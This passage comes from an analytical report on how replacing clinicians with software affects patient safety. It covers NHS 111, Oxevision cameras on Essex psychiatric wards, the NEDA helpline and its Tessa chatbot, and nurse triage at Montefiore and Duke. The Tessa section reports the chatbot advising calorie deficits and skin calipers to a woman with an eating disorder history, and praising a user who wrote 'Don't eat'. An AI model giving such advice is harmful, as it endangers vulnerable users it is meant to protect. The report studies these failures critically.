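Handlers could ask for advice from clinicians who walked around the call centre, but there were not always enough of them. One caller, a 45-year-old man with diabetes whom the investigators call Dr C, told a handler that he was short of breath and had been trying to reach a clinician. The handler waited on hold with him for 20 minutes, then told him to ring another number, which gave only non-clinical advice. He died in hospital less than three weeks later.

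The investigators also struggled to obtain call recordings. One company had not switched recording on because it assumed the terms were the same as in the influenza contract, where recording was optional and cost extra. Without recordings, nobody could properly review what handlers had told callers.

HSSIB's report covers the deaths of Dr C and three other men who had rung 111. The questionnaire cannot be blamed for all four deaths, because most of the men's calls went to the ordinary NHS 111 service, whose software did ask about other illnesses, and clinicians spoke to three of the men.

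One of the three, Ali, was 66 and had diabetes and high blood pressure. On his third call, the handler's questions led to a recommendation for an ambulance, but a clinician had to approve it. The clinician, who was assessing many patients with similar symptoms by phone, advised him to stay at home instead. Ali collapsed later that day and died. In this case the software's recommendation was more cautious than the clinician's.

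Pressure on hospitals also led the ordinary service to change its script for people staying at home. From 30 March, it stopped telling them that the problem could "be safely looked after at home" and instead told them that the NHS needed them to manage it there. HSSIB found no document recording a formal decision to accept more risk for these callers.

### Clinicians return

After the Mead inquiry, NHS England accepted that NHS 111 needed more clinical input. It planned "clinical hubs", where clinicians would assess more callers by phone. Pope and colleagues said this looked very similar to NHS Direct. In April 2020 the Covid-19 line added a clinical assessment service, with about 3,500 extra clinicians, many of them retired, to ring callers back.

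The share of callers who speak to a clinician has probably grown since. Between 2014 and 2016, about 20% of calls went to a clinician within NHS 111. More recently, about half of callers have gone on to an urgent care provider for a second triage led by a clinician, according to *Clinician-led secondary triage in England’s urgent care delivery*. The increase may be much smaller than 30 percentage points, though, because the earlier figure counts only clinicians within NHS 111. The service was already sending about 60% of callers to primary care in 2014, and many of them would have spoken to a doctor or nurse there.

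The measure also leaves out how long people wait for a clinician. According to Nuffield Trust's *NHS 111* (2025), the official figure for clinical input, as defined until 2021, counted triaged calls that a clinician answered or took over. A call would have counted whether a nurse came on the line at once or rang back hours later.

Callers whom a handler tells to look after themselves have the least protection, because they may never speak to anyone more qualified. In the pilots, handlers passed most calls that seemed suitable for self-care to a clinician before giving a final answer. A later study, cited in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care telephone triage in England*, found that 11% of patients advised to care for themselves went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of these, 88% had urgent needs and 37% (about 4% of everyone advised to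 self-care) were admitted to hospital. Some had probably got worse since the call, so these were not all mistakes. The study also found errors in the other direction, as fewer than 70% of patients whom NHS 111 referred for an ambulance or emergency department attended one.

While clinicians were returning to the phone line, NHS 111 online, launched in 2017, removed the call handler as well. Users answer the algorithm's questions themselves and may get a call back from a health professional. They completed about 662,000 sessions in April 2024, according to *eHealth Literacy and the Use of NHS 111 Online Urgent Care Service*. The online service is only for people over five, which is sensible because young children are hard to assess.

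### Which safeguards remained

The ordinary NHS 111 service kept some form of all five oversight functions, but the Covid-19 line lost more of them.

| Function | Ordinary NHS 111 | Covid-19 Response Service, spring 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Thinned: complex calls should go to clinicians, but handlers must recognise them | Lost for callers with other serious illnesses |
| Competence checks | Kept: training and mentoring before live calls | Thinned: training on one questionnaire |
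| Case review | Kept: monthly call audits | Thinned: recordings missing or hard to obtain |
| Escalation | Thinned: longer waits for clinicians by 2016 | Thinned: a very high threshold and too few clinicians |
| Accountability | Kept, but divided between NHS England and local providers | Thinned: several agencies and contractors, with unclear roles |

Local providers employ and train the handlers, while NHS England controls the questions, and this division of accountability matters when something goes wrong. South Central Ambulance Service (2025) told a coroner that it could not change the algorithms and had therefore focused its review on training. A provider that finds a dangerous question can report it, but has to keep using it until NHS England changes it.

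In its defence, NHS England says the software is only one part of a supervised system. NHS Pathways supports more than 2.5 million assessments a month. An independent group of clinicians hosted by the medical royal colleges oversees its safety. NHS England calls the constant availability of clinicians a "core system control". In a second letter to a coroner, NHS England (2026) repeated that clinical staff must supervise handlers once they work independently.

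The first letter concerned Muluembet Yohanes, who died in February 2025. She had recently had neurosurgery, and a 111 call the month before her death ended with a referral to speak to a clinician within two hours. The London Ambulance Service recommended adding neurosurgery to the supporting information for head injury and vomiting. NHS England declined, saying the software assesses symptoms and cannot include a question for every operation or disease. It added that handlers can use a separate route for patients with recent hospital treatment, and promised to review the training for that route.

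Adding a question for every operation would lengthen calls and delay help for everyone else, so it is reasonable not to. But the separate route works only if the caller mentions the operation or the handler thinks to ask about it. The vomiting pathway includes a question about surgery in the past seven days, which is a partial safeguard, but someone who had an operation eight days ago would truthfully answer no. NHS England's letter gives no figures on how often handlers recognise or miss complex calls.

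## Cameras and alarms in place of staff who watch patients

On some psychiatric wards in Essex, staff appear to have let a camera system called Oxevision take over checks that they were supposed to make in person. Nobody had approved this change, whereas NHS 111 replaced nurses with call handlers and software openly, as national policy. About half of England's mental health trusts, the NHS bodies that run these wards, have used Oxevision. Its maker sells it as an aid to staff. The company, formerly Oxehealth, recently renamed itself LIO, according to a lawyer at a July 2026 hearing of the Lampard Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health patients in Essex.

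### What staff notice during observation

Observation on a psychiatric ward means checking on a patient at set intervals, or staying with them, to make sure they are safe. Medical staff choose the level of observation according to the patient's risk. In Essex, the levels range from hourly checks (level 1) to constant watching. Staff check many patients in England every 15 minutes, even at night, when the nurse may do little more than confirm that the patient is breathing and may wake them by doing so.

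A nurse can do much more on a daytime visit. She can ask how a phone call went, see that lunch is untouched, remove something dangerous from the room, or decide to stay and talk. Patients may tell her things they would not have pressed a call button to report.

*Morgan-Rose Hart* (Hayes, 2023), a coroner's report on the death of an 18-year-old patient, gives examples of what staff can miss. Known signs that Hart was getting worse included doing her make-up, spending more time alone and losing weight. The staff who looked after her every day did not have this information, and they neither noticed nor recorded the changes. They also made few attempts to engage with her, and the inquest jury found that she felt they had no time for her. A normal pulse reading would not have revealed these changes or how she felt.

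### How Oxevision works

An infrared camera sits near the ceiling in a corner of the patient's bedroom. Software estimates the pulse from tiny changes in skin colour and the breathing rate from the rise and fall of the chest, according to the BBC's *Grave concerns over patient safety system in mental health units*. It also tracks the patient's location and sends alerts to tablets and to a monitor in the nurses' station.

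Wards switch on different alerts depending on their patients. *Economic evaluation of a vision-based patient monitoring and management system* (2022) describes alerts for a patient who spends a long time in the bathroom or by a doorway, which may be a sign of self-harm, and for an older patient who gets out of bed and might fall. Staff have no continuous video feed. They can watch up to 15 seconds of video when they take a pulse and breathing reading, and up to 15 seconds of blurred video when they respond to an alert.

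The system cannot take these readings while the patient is in the bathroom, so it times how long they are there instead. On Hart's ward, it alerted staff after three minutes, and they then had to check on the patient in person.

In principle, cameras and alarms improve on checks at intervals. If something goes wrong at a random moment between checks, the patient waits an average of seven and a half minutes for the next one when checks are every 15 minutes, and half an hour when they are hourly. An alert after three minutes could bring help much sooner, but only if someone goes to the room.

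### Morgan-Rose Hart and Elise Sebastian

Hart was detained on a ward in Harlow. Staff had watched her one-to-one because she was at high risk of self-harm, but had since reduced her observation level. On 6 July 2022 they last checked on her in person at 14:06. They missed the next hourly check and the ones after it, and wrote entries on the observation sheets that CCTV later showed were incorrect.

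At 15:31 someone used a display to reset the bathroom alert for her room. Staff then tried several times to take her pulse and breathing through Oxevision, but the screen showed that she was in the bathroom, so they got no reading, and nobody went to look. A member of staff found her unresponsive at 16:20, about 50 minutes after the reset and 2 hours 14 minutes after the last physical check. She died six days later. The jury concluded that she died by misadventure, contributed to by neglect.

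The bathroom alert correctly warned that Hart needed a visit. Staff had begun missing checks earlier, since by 15:31 nobody had seen her in person for 85 minutes. But the jury also found that staff had mainly used Oxevision for observations below Level 3, and that resetting or muting alerts without following the procedure contributed to her being left alone. The design may have made it easier to skip the procedure. If staff had been able to clear a bathroom alert only at the patient's door, they would have had to walk to the room first.

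Elise Sebastian, who was 16, died in April 2021 after an incident on a children's ward in Colchester run by the same trust, Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust. Staff had to keep her in sight at all times when she was in her bedroom. Hayes (2026) reports in *Elise Sebastian* that she went into her bedroom alone at about 18:10 and that staff found her unresponsive at about 18:29. Her observation log recorded her in a communal area at both 18:10 and 18:20.

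Oxevision was new to the ward and did not work properly because of poor WiFi. The managers overseeing the pilot had told the ward to have someone watch the fixed monitor in the office until the problem was solved, but the ward did not do this. Some staff had no training in the system.

Media accounts of Elise's death make the alert's role sound clearer than it was. The BBC reported inquest evidence that the alert system was muted and that she was alone for 28 minutes, but the times in the coroner's report give about 19 minutes. Hayes also records a dispute about whether staff could turn down or mute the office terminal. The inquest established that a doctor had once turned the volume down, but in an unrelated incident.

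Oxevision was probably not the main reason for Elise's death. Staff had been ordered to keep her in sight in person and should have done so whether or not the cameras worked. The jury named two main causes. One was poor observation, due to short staffing and falsified records. The other was that she could get into her room, in an isolated part of the ward, without staff taking her observation level into account.

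The camera images also helped expose the false entries in her log. The trust could have used the images' timings in its own investigation after her death, but it missed the falsification. Recordings of patients' movements can therefore strengthen case reviews if somebody compares them with what staff wrote.

### From an extra check to a replacement

In Hart's case, Hayes wrote that entries on patients' observation sheets should have raised a concern that some staff were using Oxevision instead of face-to-face checks. If so, the camera had gone from supplementing those checks to replacing them, with no announcement, no job losses and no test of whether it could do the job alone.

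Conditions on Elise's ward show how this can happen, although the coroner did not find that it had happened there. The person assigned to observations had to make about 66 in an hour, or one every 55 seconds, including the time spent walking between patients and writing up the results. Managers knew that this was impossible. A worker under that pressure has an obvious reason to take a breathing rate from a tablet and move on. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may add to the problem, but an overworked nurse could rely on the screen even while knowing that it is second best.

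Managers may not notice the change, because a completed sheet can look much the same whether the nurse went to the room or looked at a screen. On Hart's ward, nurses in charge approved sheets that recorded no therapeutic engagement. The two inquests found failures in all five oversight functions, and many of these failures did not depend on Oxevision.

| Function | Intended safeguard | What the inquests found |
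|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Oxevision supplements face-to-face checks | Staff on Hart's ward mainly used it for observations below Level 3 |
| Competence checks | Staff know how to use the system and observe patients | Some staff on Elise's ward had no Oxevision training; many were new bank or agency workers |
| Case review | Senior nurses check the sheets, and the trust investigates deaths | Nurses approved inadequate sheets, and both trust investigations had serious gaps |
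| Escalation | A bathroom alert leads to a visit | Someone reset Hart's alert and nobody visited |
| Accountability | The trust can identify who did what, and managers follow up known faults | Staff shared security passes, so nobody could establish who reset the alert; the Oxevision project board did not ask why it received no fault reports |

Most of these failures could have occurred on a ward without cameras. Staff can falsify a paper log anywhere, and an understaffed ward will miss checks however it records them. With Oxevision, staff can also feel that they have checked on a patient when they have only looked at a screen. Two deaths at one trust cannot show how common this is across England.

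### Evidence of benefit

Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety and quality, gave evidence to the Lampard Inquiry on 13 October 2025 (*Hearing Day 27*, 2025). She cited 1,774 incidents in which the system had helped staff respond to situations that could otherwise have seriously harmed patients. She also said it had played a critical role in preventing serious incidents, including falls on a dementia ward, and that it freed staff from paperwork. She accepted that it might not be suitable for everyone, and that filming a patient 24 hours a day was "possibly" a very significant invasion of privacy.

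Some of those 1,774 patients may well have avoided serious injury because of an alert. But the number alone cannot show whether wards are safer with Oxevision, because nurses would have found some of these patients anyway and there is no comparison with similar wards that rely on staff checks. A fair assessment would also need to count the alerts staff ignored and the emergencies the system missed.

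The most favourable safety figure is a reported 44% fall in bedroom self-harm on wards using such systems, but most of the evidence on self-harm came from one study. The figure comes from a review of 68 documents and 11 interviews, which England's care regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), commissioned from the consultancy SQW and published in *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025). One trust also reported 26% less use of restraint on four psychiatric intensive care units.

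SQW judged the evidence on self-harm to be limited. Some patients' accounts suggested that the cameras could increase the risk of self-harm or change the form it took. Much of the evidence came from people or organisations with a particular view of the technology, and several studies and interviews included calls for more independent research. SQW also warned that relying too much on the technology could lead to unsafe practices.

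The economic evaluation estimated that Oxevision saves £272 per patient on acute adult wards and £4,591 per patient on dementia wards. It compared data from before and after Coventry and Warwickshire Partnership NHS Trust introduced the cameras. It had no comparison group, so other changes on the wards during the study could explain some of the difference. It also left out severe assaults and severe falls because there were too few to analyse, so it has little bearing on the rare, serious incidents that matter most for safety.

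In both settings, the largest saving came from fewer hours of one-to-one observation.

| | Acute adult wards | Dementia wards |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated saving per ward per year | £29,827 | £294,501 |
| Fall in one-to-one observation hours | 20%, not statistically significant | 71%, statistically significant |
| Fall needed for cash savings alone to cover the cost | 33% | 52% |

On acute wards, the model showed savings only when it included an uncertain reduction in one-to-one observation hours. Even then, the trust would have saved less on extra staff than the system cost, and the rest of the estimated benefit was time that permanent staff could spend on other work. The financial case is much stronger on dementia wards, where night-time falls in bedrooms also dropped by 48%.

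A patient whose falls are under control may no longer need one-to-one observation, and may be glad of the privacy. But the cost figures give a hospital short of money a reason to cut the time staff spend watching patients. On an acute ward, a drop in one-to-one hours could mean that patients were safer or that staff had become too confident in the cameras, and the cost figures alone don't show which.

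In July 2026 the inquiry also questioned a consultant mental health nurse and two biostatisticians, whom it had appointed as expert witnesses, about the evidence for the system's benefits. *Mental Health Monitoring Tech Lacks Clinical Evidence, UK Inquiry Finds* (GMJ News, 2026) reports expert testimony that no peer-reviewed clinical trial had shown that Oxevision prevents harm to patients. This was testimony, although the headline presents it as a finding by the inquiry. The system may still work, but without such a trial nobody has good evidence that it could safely replace staff checks.

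### National guidance and the Lampard Inquiry

National guidance treats the cameras as a supplement to staff. CQC's *Brief guide*, updated in August 2025, tells inspectors that hospitals should not use these systems to reduce staff numbers. Staff should be trained and able to show that they still meet patients' needs for in-person care. Each patient should have a care plan or risk assessment that covers the technology. NHS England has also published principles to help clinicians decide whether such technology is appropriate, effective and the least restrictive option.

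Inspectors will find the rule about staff numbers hard to enforce if the change is informal, because a ward can keep the same number of employees while they spend less time with patients. To detect that, an inspector would have to compare observation sheets with door records or camera timings, or ask patients when staff last came to talk to them.

Responsibility for these systems is also divided between CQC, which inspects the hospitals, and a separate agency, which regulates the medical devices within the systems. In *Whose job is it anyway?* (2026), Stop Oxevision, a campaign group that includes current and former patients, accuses national bodies of passing responsibility to one another. The group says its work led NHS England to write to trusts in 2023 and later to refer ten of them to CQC.

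Consent has become a second major issue. Sophie Alderman, aged 27, killed herself in an Essex hospital in August 2022 while Oxevision was monitoring her. Her mother, Tammy Smith, said that Alderman's illness made her afraid of being spied on and that there was no clear record that she had consented to the camera (Hits Radio, *Controversial cameras for monitoring mental health patients subject of inquiry*). Smith believes that the monitoring contributed to her daughter's paranoia; if so, the camera that staff relied on to keep Alderman safe may have made her more distressed.

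In March 2026 the health ombudsman ordered the Essex trust to compensate a patient over its use of Oxevision. According to Stop Oxevision's *Lampard Inquiry July 2026 hearings about vision based monitoring (Oxevision/LIO)* (2026), the trust considered pausing the system but kept it with new controls. The cameras are now off unless a patient gives informed consent. This protects patients' choice, but it does not address what happens if a patient consents and staff then visit less often.

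At a hearing on 20 October 2026, Peter Mant, who represents more than 70 bereaved families, asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. He argued that staff had used remote monitoring in place of visits, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension*. The inquiry also heard that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years. To tell whether the system raised or lowered the risk, we would also need to know how many patients it monitored and how many similar patients died without it.

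Kate Lampard, who chairs the inquiry, has said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that "might pose an urgent risk to patient safety" (quoted in Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks*). The October hearings were the last on observation and technology before she considers whether to do so, according to *the Lampard Inquiry, Oxevision, and the risks of for-profit surveillance tech* by the National Survivor User Network, a mental health charity. By mid-November there were no reports that she had made a recommendation on Oxevision.

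Suspending Oxevision suddenly would also have risks. A ward that depends on the cameras would need enough staff to resume checks in person, and the wards in these inquests had trouble completing checks even with the system installed. Any order to switch it off should therefore include a plan for who will do the in-person checks.

### Heart monitors in Ohio

In November 2026, Mercy Health's hospital in Springfield, Ohio, announced that it would phase out its telemetry technicians, who follow patients' heart rhythms on screens and alert nurses to problems. Wilkins (2026), in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*, reports that dozens of technicians will lose their jobs.

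The hospital says it is upgrading its monitoring technology "to bring critical information closer to the bedside" and to support more direct and responsive care. The new equipment is meant to send patient data straight to caregivers in real time. Wilkins describes the replacement as AI, but in its quoted statements the hospital does not use the term or explain how the software will analyze heart rhythms. A healthcare union, SEIU District 1199, was meeting managers to discuss what would happen to the workers.

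The technicians work under nurses' supervision. The job description in Mercy Health's *Telemetry Tech* requires them to interpret the monitors accurately and report changes from a patient's usual rhythm. They therefore filter alarms for the nurses and are a second person who might notice that something is wrong. Once they leave, the nurses who supervised them may have to do more of this work themselves, between other tasks.

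How much extra work this creates depends on how well the software filters alarms. Suppose 40 patients' monitors produce 120 alarms an hour, and a technician correctly dismisses nine in ten as harmless, so the nurses receive 12 calls an hour. If all 120 alarms went straight to eight nurses, each would get one every four minutes and might soon start to ignore them. But if the software filtered alarms as well as the technician did, nurses would get the important warnings sooner because they wouldn't have to wait for someone to call.

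Nurses also need to know who is responsible if the software dismisses an alarm that mattered. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) found that hospitals often expect American nurses to work with untested AI tools without telling them who is responsible for the tools' mistakes.

Nobody knows yet how the change in Springfield will affect patients. Because the hospital announced the change in advance, it can still measure how quickly nurses respond to dangerous rhythms while the technicians are there, and run the new system alongside them before they leave. It could then compare response times, missed events and the number of alarms each nurse receives. Wards that gradually come to rely on a camera have no such baseline, because nobody recorded when staff stopped checking on patients in person.

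## Helplines, therapy programmes and nursing jobs handed to software

In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed a helpline staffed by people and promoted a chatbot called Tessa. It withdrew the chatbot at the end of May, after Tessa gave dieting advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders. Researchers had tested Tessa in a randomised trial and spent months reading and correcting its conversations, but the version in use in 2023 was different from the one they had tested.

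### The helpline and its closure

The helpline had answered calls, texts and online messages for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Five or six paid staff and two supervisors ran it with 90 to 165 volunteers, according to KFF Health News' *What Does a Chatbot Know About Eating Disorders?* One volunteer, a 20-year-old student, recalled a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders.

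This was delegated care with little oversight. NEDA's vice president, Lauren Smolar, said the volunteers had no crisis training. Demand had more than doubled since the pandemic began, so the helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies could take 6 to 11 days. The paid staff felt overwhelmed and formed a union. Vice's *Eating Disorder Helpline Fires Staff, Transitions to Chatbot After Unionization* quotes one of them, who wrote that they had asked for adequate staffing and ongoing training and "didn't even ask for more money".

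The union's election win became official on 27 March 2023. Four days later, NEDA's board chair told the staff that their jobs would end in June, "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". NEDA also asked the volunteers to stop supporting people one-to-one and test the chatbot instead, according to Vice.

NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the closure and blamed the long waits and its growing legal liability. It said it now had a legal duty to report self-harm, suicidal thoughts and child abuse, which changed how it had to train people and raised its insurance premiums. The waits were a serious problem, and a charity may reasonably decide it cannot run a crisis service with untrained volunteers. But closing the line reduces liability partly because no one at the charity hears about the danger any more, and the 11-year-old would be just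 as much at risk.

The association also denied that it was replacing people with software, telling Vice that Tessa was "NOT a replacement for the Helpline" but a completely different program. On 7 June its chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people had confused two separate decisions, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa was indeed a different service. It taught a course on body image and could not hold an open conversation, so it could never have done most of the helpline's work. That difference is hard to reconcile with the board chair's reference to a "transition to Tessa".

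In late May Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had developed an eating disorder as a child, tried the chatbot, Tessa. It told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 calories a day less than she burned. It also recommended skin calipers, which measure body fat, according to CBS News' *Eating disorder helpline shuts down AI chatbot that gave bad advice*. Such advice can worsen an eating disorder. Maxwell said NEDA first posted that her account was a lie, then deleted the post when she sent screenshots, according to Morris (2023), *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*. A psychologist who treats eating disorders got similar answers from the chatbot.

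NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, less than 24 hours after receiving the screenshots and two days before the planned transition. The chatbot had not been running the helpline, although some headlines gave that impression. Tessa had been online since February 2022, and for nearly all of that time people who needed more than a course could still contact the helpline.

### The chatbot that researchers tested

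The chatbot Tessa did well for a cheap automated course in a trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, reported in *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). About half the women used Tessa and the rest went on a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen by 0.19 standard deviations more in the chatbot group, which is a small effect. The odds of remaining free of an eating disorder were about twice as high with the chatbot (odds ratio 2.13, 1.26 to 3.59). Depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups.

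The results of the Tessa trial don't apply to most of the people who would contact a helpline, because the researchers excluded anyone who already seemed to have an eating disorder. Those women fell outside the chatbot's scope, so the researchers gave them details of a treatment database and of NEDA's helpline. NEDA planned to close that helpline and keep the chatbot.

Seven of the researchers also reviewed Tessa's transcripts, dividing them up every month from December 2019 to May 2020 (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022, *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*). In one of the alarming exchanges they found, Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, the user replied "Don't eat", and Tessa told the user to "pat yourself on the back". The team changed the reply to neutral thanks, which removed the praise but still did not address the user's plan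 to stop eating.

Tessa's crisis module, which reacted to certain words, went off nine times. In one case, a user wrote about "only hurting myself with these conversations", meaning negative talk about her body. Tessa asked about suicide and then got stuck in a loop until the user left. The team kept the module on because it might catch a real emergency. From March 2020, after many corrections, the reviewers found only minor errors in 26,305 lines of user comments. They still advised regular review of finished chatbots, since any later change could introduce new faults.

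In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, so Tessa could compose new replies as well as choose among prewritten ones. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

| | Version the researchers tested | Version online in May 2023 |
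|---|---|---|
| Replies | Prewritten | Prewritten, plus generated answers to questions |
| Users | Women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder but without one | The public |
| Review | Researchers read transcripts every month | Outsiders' complaints led to the known corrections |
| People who already had an eating disorder | Sent to the helpline and a treatment database | The helpline was closing |
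| Control of changes | Researchers edited the script and tracked each change | Cass and NEDA disagree about who approved the new feature |

Tessa had problems besides generative AI. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating disorders charity, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa told her to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps. Rauws said this advice was part of the prewritten script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, the psychologist who led Tessa's design, said her team had not written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA itself reported a bad answer from the generative feature. Thompson said she did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA had a warning months before Maxwell's test. Either way, the charity, the company and the designers could not agree on who had written or approved what Tessa told people, which is a failure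 of accountability.

Even the tested version of Tessa included an AI algorithm, so *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that it was not truly rule-based. The paper cites Tessa's inappropriate replies as evidence, but they are poor evidence because they came from the script. When a user said she hated her appearance and had no friends, Tessa answered "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" because the script gave everyone that reply. Chan and colleagues used the algorithm, which judged whether a message was positive or negative, to correct such mistakes. A fixed script can also do harm, but reviewers can find the bad line and rewrite it for all future users, whereas they cannot read generated answers in advance.

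Reviewing Tessa's conversations would not have taken many staff. The researchers spent at most 60 hours reading transcripts from 2,409 users, or about a minute and a half per user. At that rate, reading the conversations of 70,000 people a year would take about 1,750 hours, roughly one full-time job. Generated answers need closer reading than scripted ones, so the work might take several times longer, but even four reviewers would have been fewer than the paid staff who lost their jobs. Monthly review might well have caught the dieting advice before Maxwell did.

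### Internet therapy with and without a guide

Tessa had itself replaced a human helper. Its course came from Student Bodies, an online programme in which a moderator gave users feedback and encouragement. Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that the programme had worked better with a moderator, but that this was "not the most scalable" approach. The team hoped a chatbot could do part of the moderator's job.

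Trials of other programmes show how much a human guide adds. In guided self-help, the user works through lessons alone but has regular contact, often by email or phone, with a person who explains the material, helps with obstacles and reviews progress. Unguided self-help provides the same lessons, perhaps with automatic reminders, but no human guide.

*Self-Guided Psychological Interventions for the Treatment and Prevention of Eating Disorders* (Linardon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined ten trials that randomly assigned people to an intervention with or without a guide. Symptoms afterwards were 0.26 standard deviations lower in people with a guide, so about 60% of them would do better than the average person without one. The odds of stopping bingeing or purging completely were 44% lower without a guide (odds ratio 0.56, 0.35 to 0.88).

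The table lists this result alongside trials that compared unguided programmes with control groups. The figures for depression and anxiety come from *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design in Unguided Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*.

| Comparison | Difference in symptoms, standard deviations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders: guided better than unguided | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.39) | Linardon and colleagues |
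| Eating disorders: unguided better than a waiting list | 0.51 (0.35 to 0.66) | Linardon and colleagues |
| Eating disorders: unguided better than other controls, such as a self-help book or usual care | 0.18 (0.07 to 0.28) | Linardon and colleagues |
| Depression: unguided better than controls | 0.31 (0.24 to 0.38) | *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design* |
| Anxiety: unguided better than controls | 0.45 (0.33 to 0.56) | *Exploring the Role of Persuasive Design* |

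Unguided programmes clearly help people, so removing the guide loses only part of the benefit, though a considerable part. For eating disorders, adding a guide seems to help at least as much as using an unguided programme instead of a book or usual care, although the two effects were measured in different sets of trials.

Results vary more between individual trials. *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry* compared guided and unguided versions of a programme with a waiting list. Both versions reduced anxiety considerably, but the estimated improvement on a worry questionnaire was about twice as large with a therapist's support. Only the guided group had significantly better sleep and less depression than the waiting list. A review, *Self-directed Technology-Based Therapeutic Methods for Adult Patients Receiving Mental Health Services*, describes one trial in which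 a psychotherapist's guidance made no significant difference to depression. In another, guided patients were less depressed at 4 months but not at 12.

In the eating disorder trials, people were about as likely to drop out with a guide as without one (odds ratio 0.97, 0.66 to 1.44), which doesn't support the common assumption that guides work by stopping users from giving up. However, the trials measured dropout by whether people completed the follow-up assessment, which someone can do after abandoning the lessons. In one anxiety trial in the review, more people completed the programme when they had support by phone or email.

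*The Effects of Nonclinician Guidance on Effectiveness and Process Outcomes* found that digital programmes guided by people who were not clinicians worked better than unguided ones. In services that are short of professionals, a lay worker with a few hours a week may therefore be able to provide much of the benefit that unguided programmes lack.

These trials say much less about safety. Linardon and colleagues pooled ten outcomes, and the share of people who got worse was not one of them. An average can hide such harm. The trials also removed a person who encouraged users through a set course, whereas NEDA closed a line that people could contact about anything. No one randomised callers between the helpline and Tessa, so the loss of 0.26 standard deviations cannot stand in for what NEDA's callers lost. (Trials of generative therapy chatbots, which can hold an open conversation, are a separate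 body of evidence.)

### Nurses at Montefiore and Duke

In July 2026 Montefiore Medical Center, a hospital in the Bronx, New York, laid off 12 nurses who did utilisation review. These nurses read patients' charts and explained to insurers why the care a doctor had ordered was medically necessary. Their union says the hospital replaced them with AI-powered software from Datavant.

Nurses at several New York hospitals began a 41-day strike in January and won a three-year contract with protections against AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). When the utilisation review nurses returned, they had to start using Datavant's tool. The Real News' *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them* reports that they thought the tool was there to clear the strike backlog, but managers told them to keep using it after case numbers returned to normal. A few months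 later, they lost their jobs.

The union, NYSNA, called the layoffs a breach of the new contract. In *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026), it warned that software might drop complicated cases, leaving operations without an insurer's approval. Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for 39 years, asked the hospital to "keep a licensed nurse on the final review". The union also objected to giving patients' records to Datavant, which it said had partnerships with Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. In *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, the Bronx Times reported that it could not confirm a direct connection, and the hospital said the technology had none.

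Montefiore called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading" and described the software as a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Protesters planned to rally at the hospital on 4 September as part of a national day of action, according to *National Day of Action set for Sept. 4 to protest AI* (2026).

Both descriptions of the work are partly true. The nurses did not treat patients, and sending records to an insurer is paperwork. But Shuler said the job also involved complex discussions of medication changes and discharge plans. If those discussions sometimes changed an insurer's mind, patients could lose care even if no one at the bedside made a mistake. Results from the months when the nurses used the tool cannot show whether this will happen, because the nurses may have corrected its errors. Neither the union's warning nor the hospital's assurance has much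 evidence behind it yet. Montefiore could provide some by publishing how often insurers refused to pay, how many refusals it got reversed and how long approvals took, both before the tool arrived and after the nurses left.

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina has kept its triage nurses but added an AI voice agent to their phone line. The agent takes calls, collects information and filters out non-clinical requests, such as scheduling, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*. Hughes (2026) reports in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in a pilot, and that Duke is now extending the agent to all eight of its locations.

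This arrangement is better than Montefiore's for a patient whose problem is hard to judge, because a nurse is still available to take the call. But the pilot's main figure measures workload, so it cannot show whether the agent removed only scheduling requests from nurses' calls or also held back some sick patients. Some callers may also reach a nurse after the agent has taken their details, so the number who speak to a nurse may have fallen by less than two-thirds.

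The agent now does a small part of the nurses' triage because it decides which calls are clinical. Suppose nurses used to get 600 calls a week directly and now get 200. If 1% of the other 400 callers mention something urgent, such as a fever during chemotherapy, four patients a week depend on the agent to recognise it. Chatbots tested on written emergencies missed some of them. Duke could check the agent with little work by reviewing a random sample of the calls it didn't pass to nurses. If it mishandled 1% of those calls, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake. In this example, the agent handles that many calls in less than a week.

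### Whether to compare software with no help

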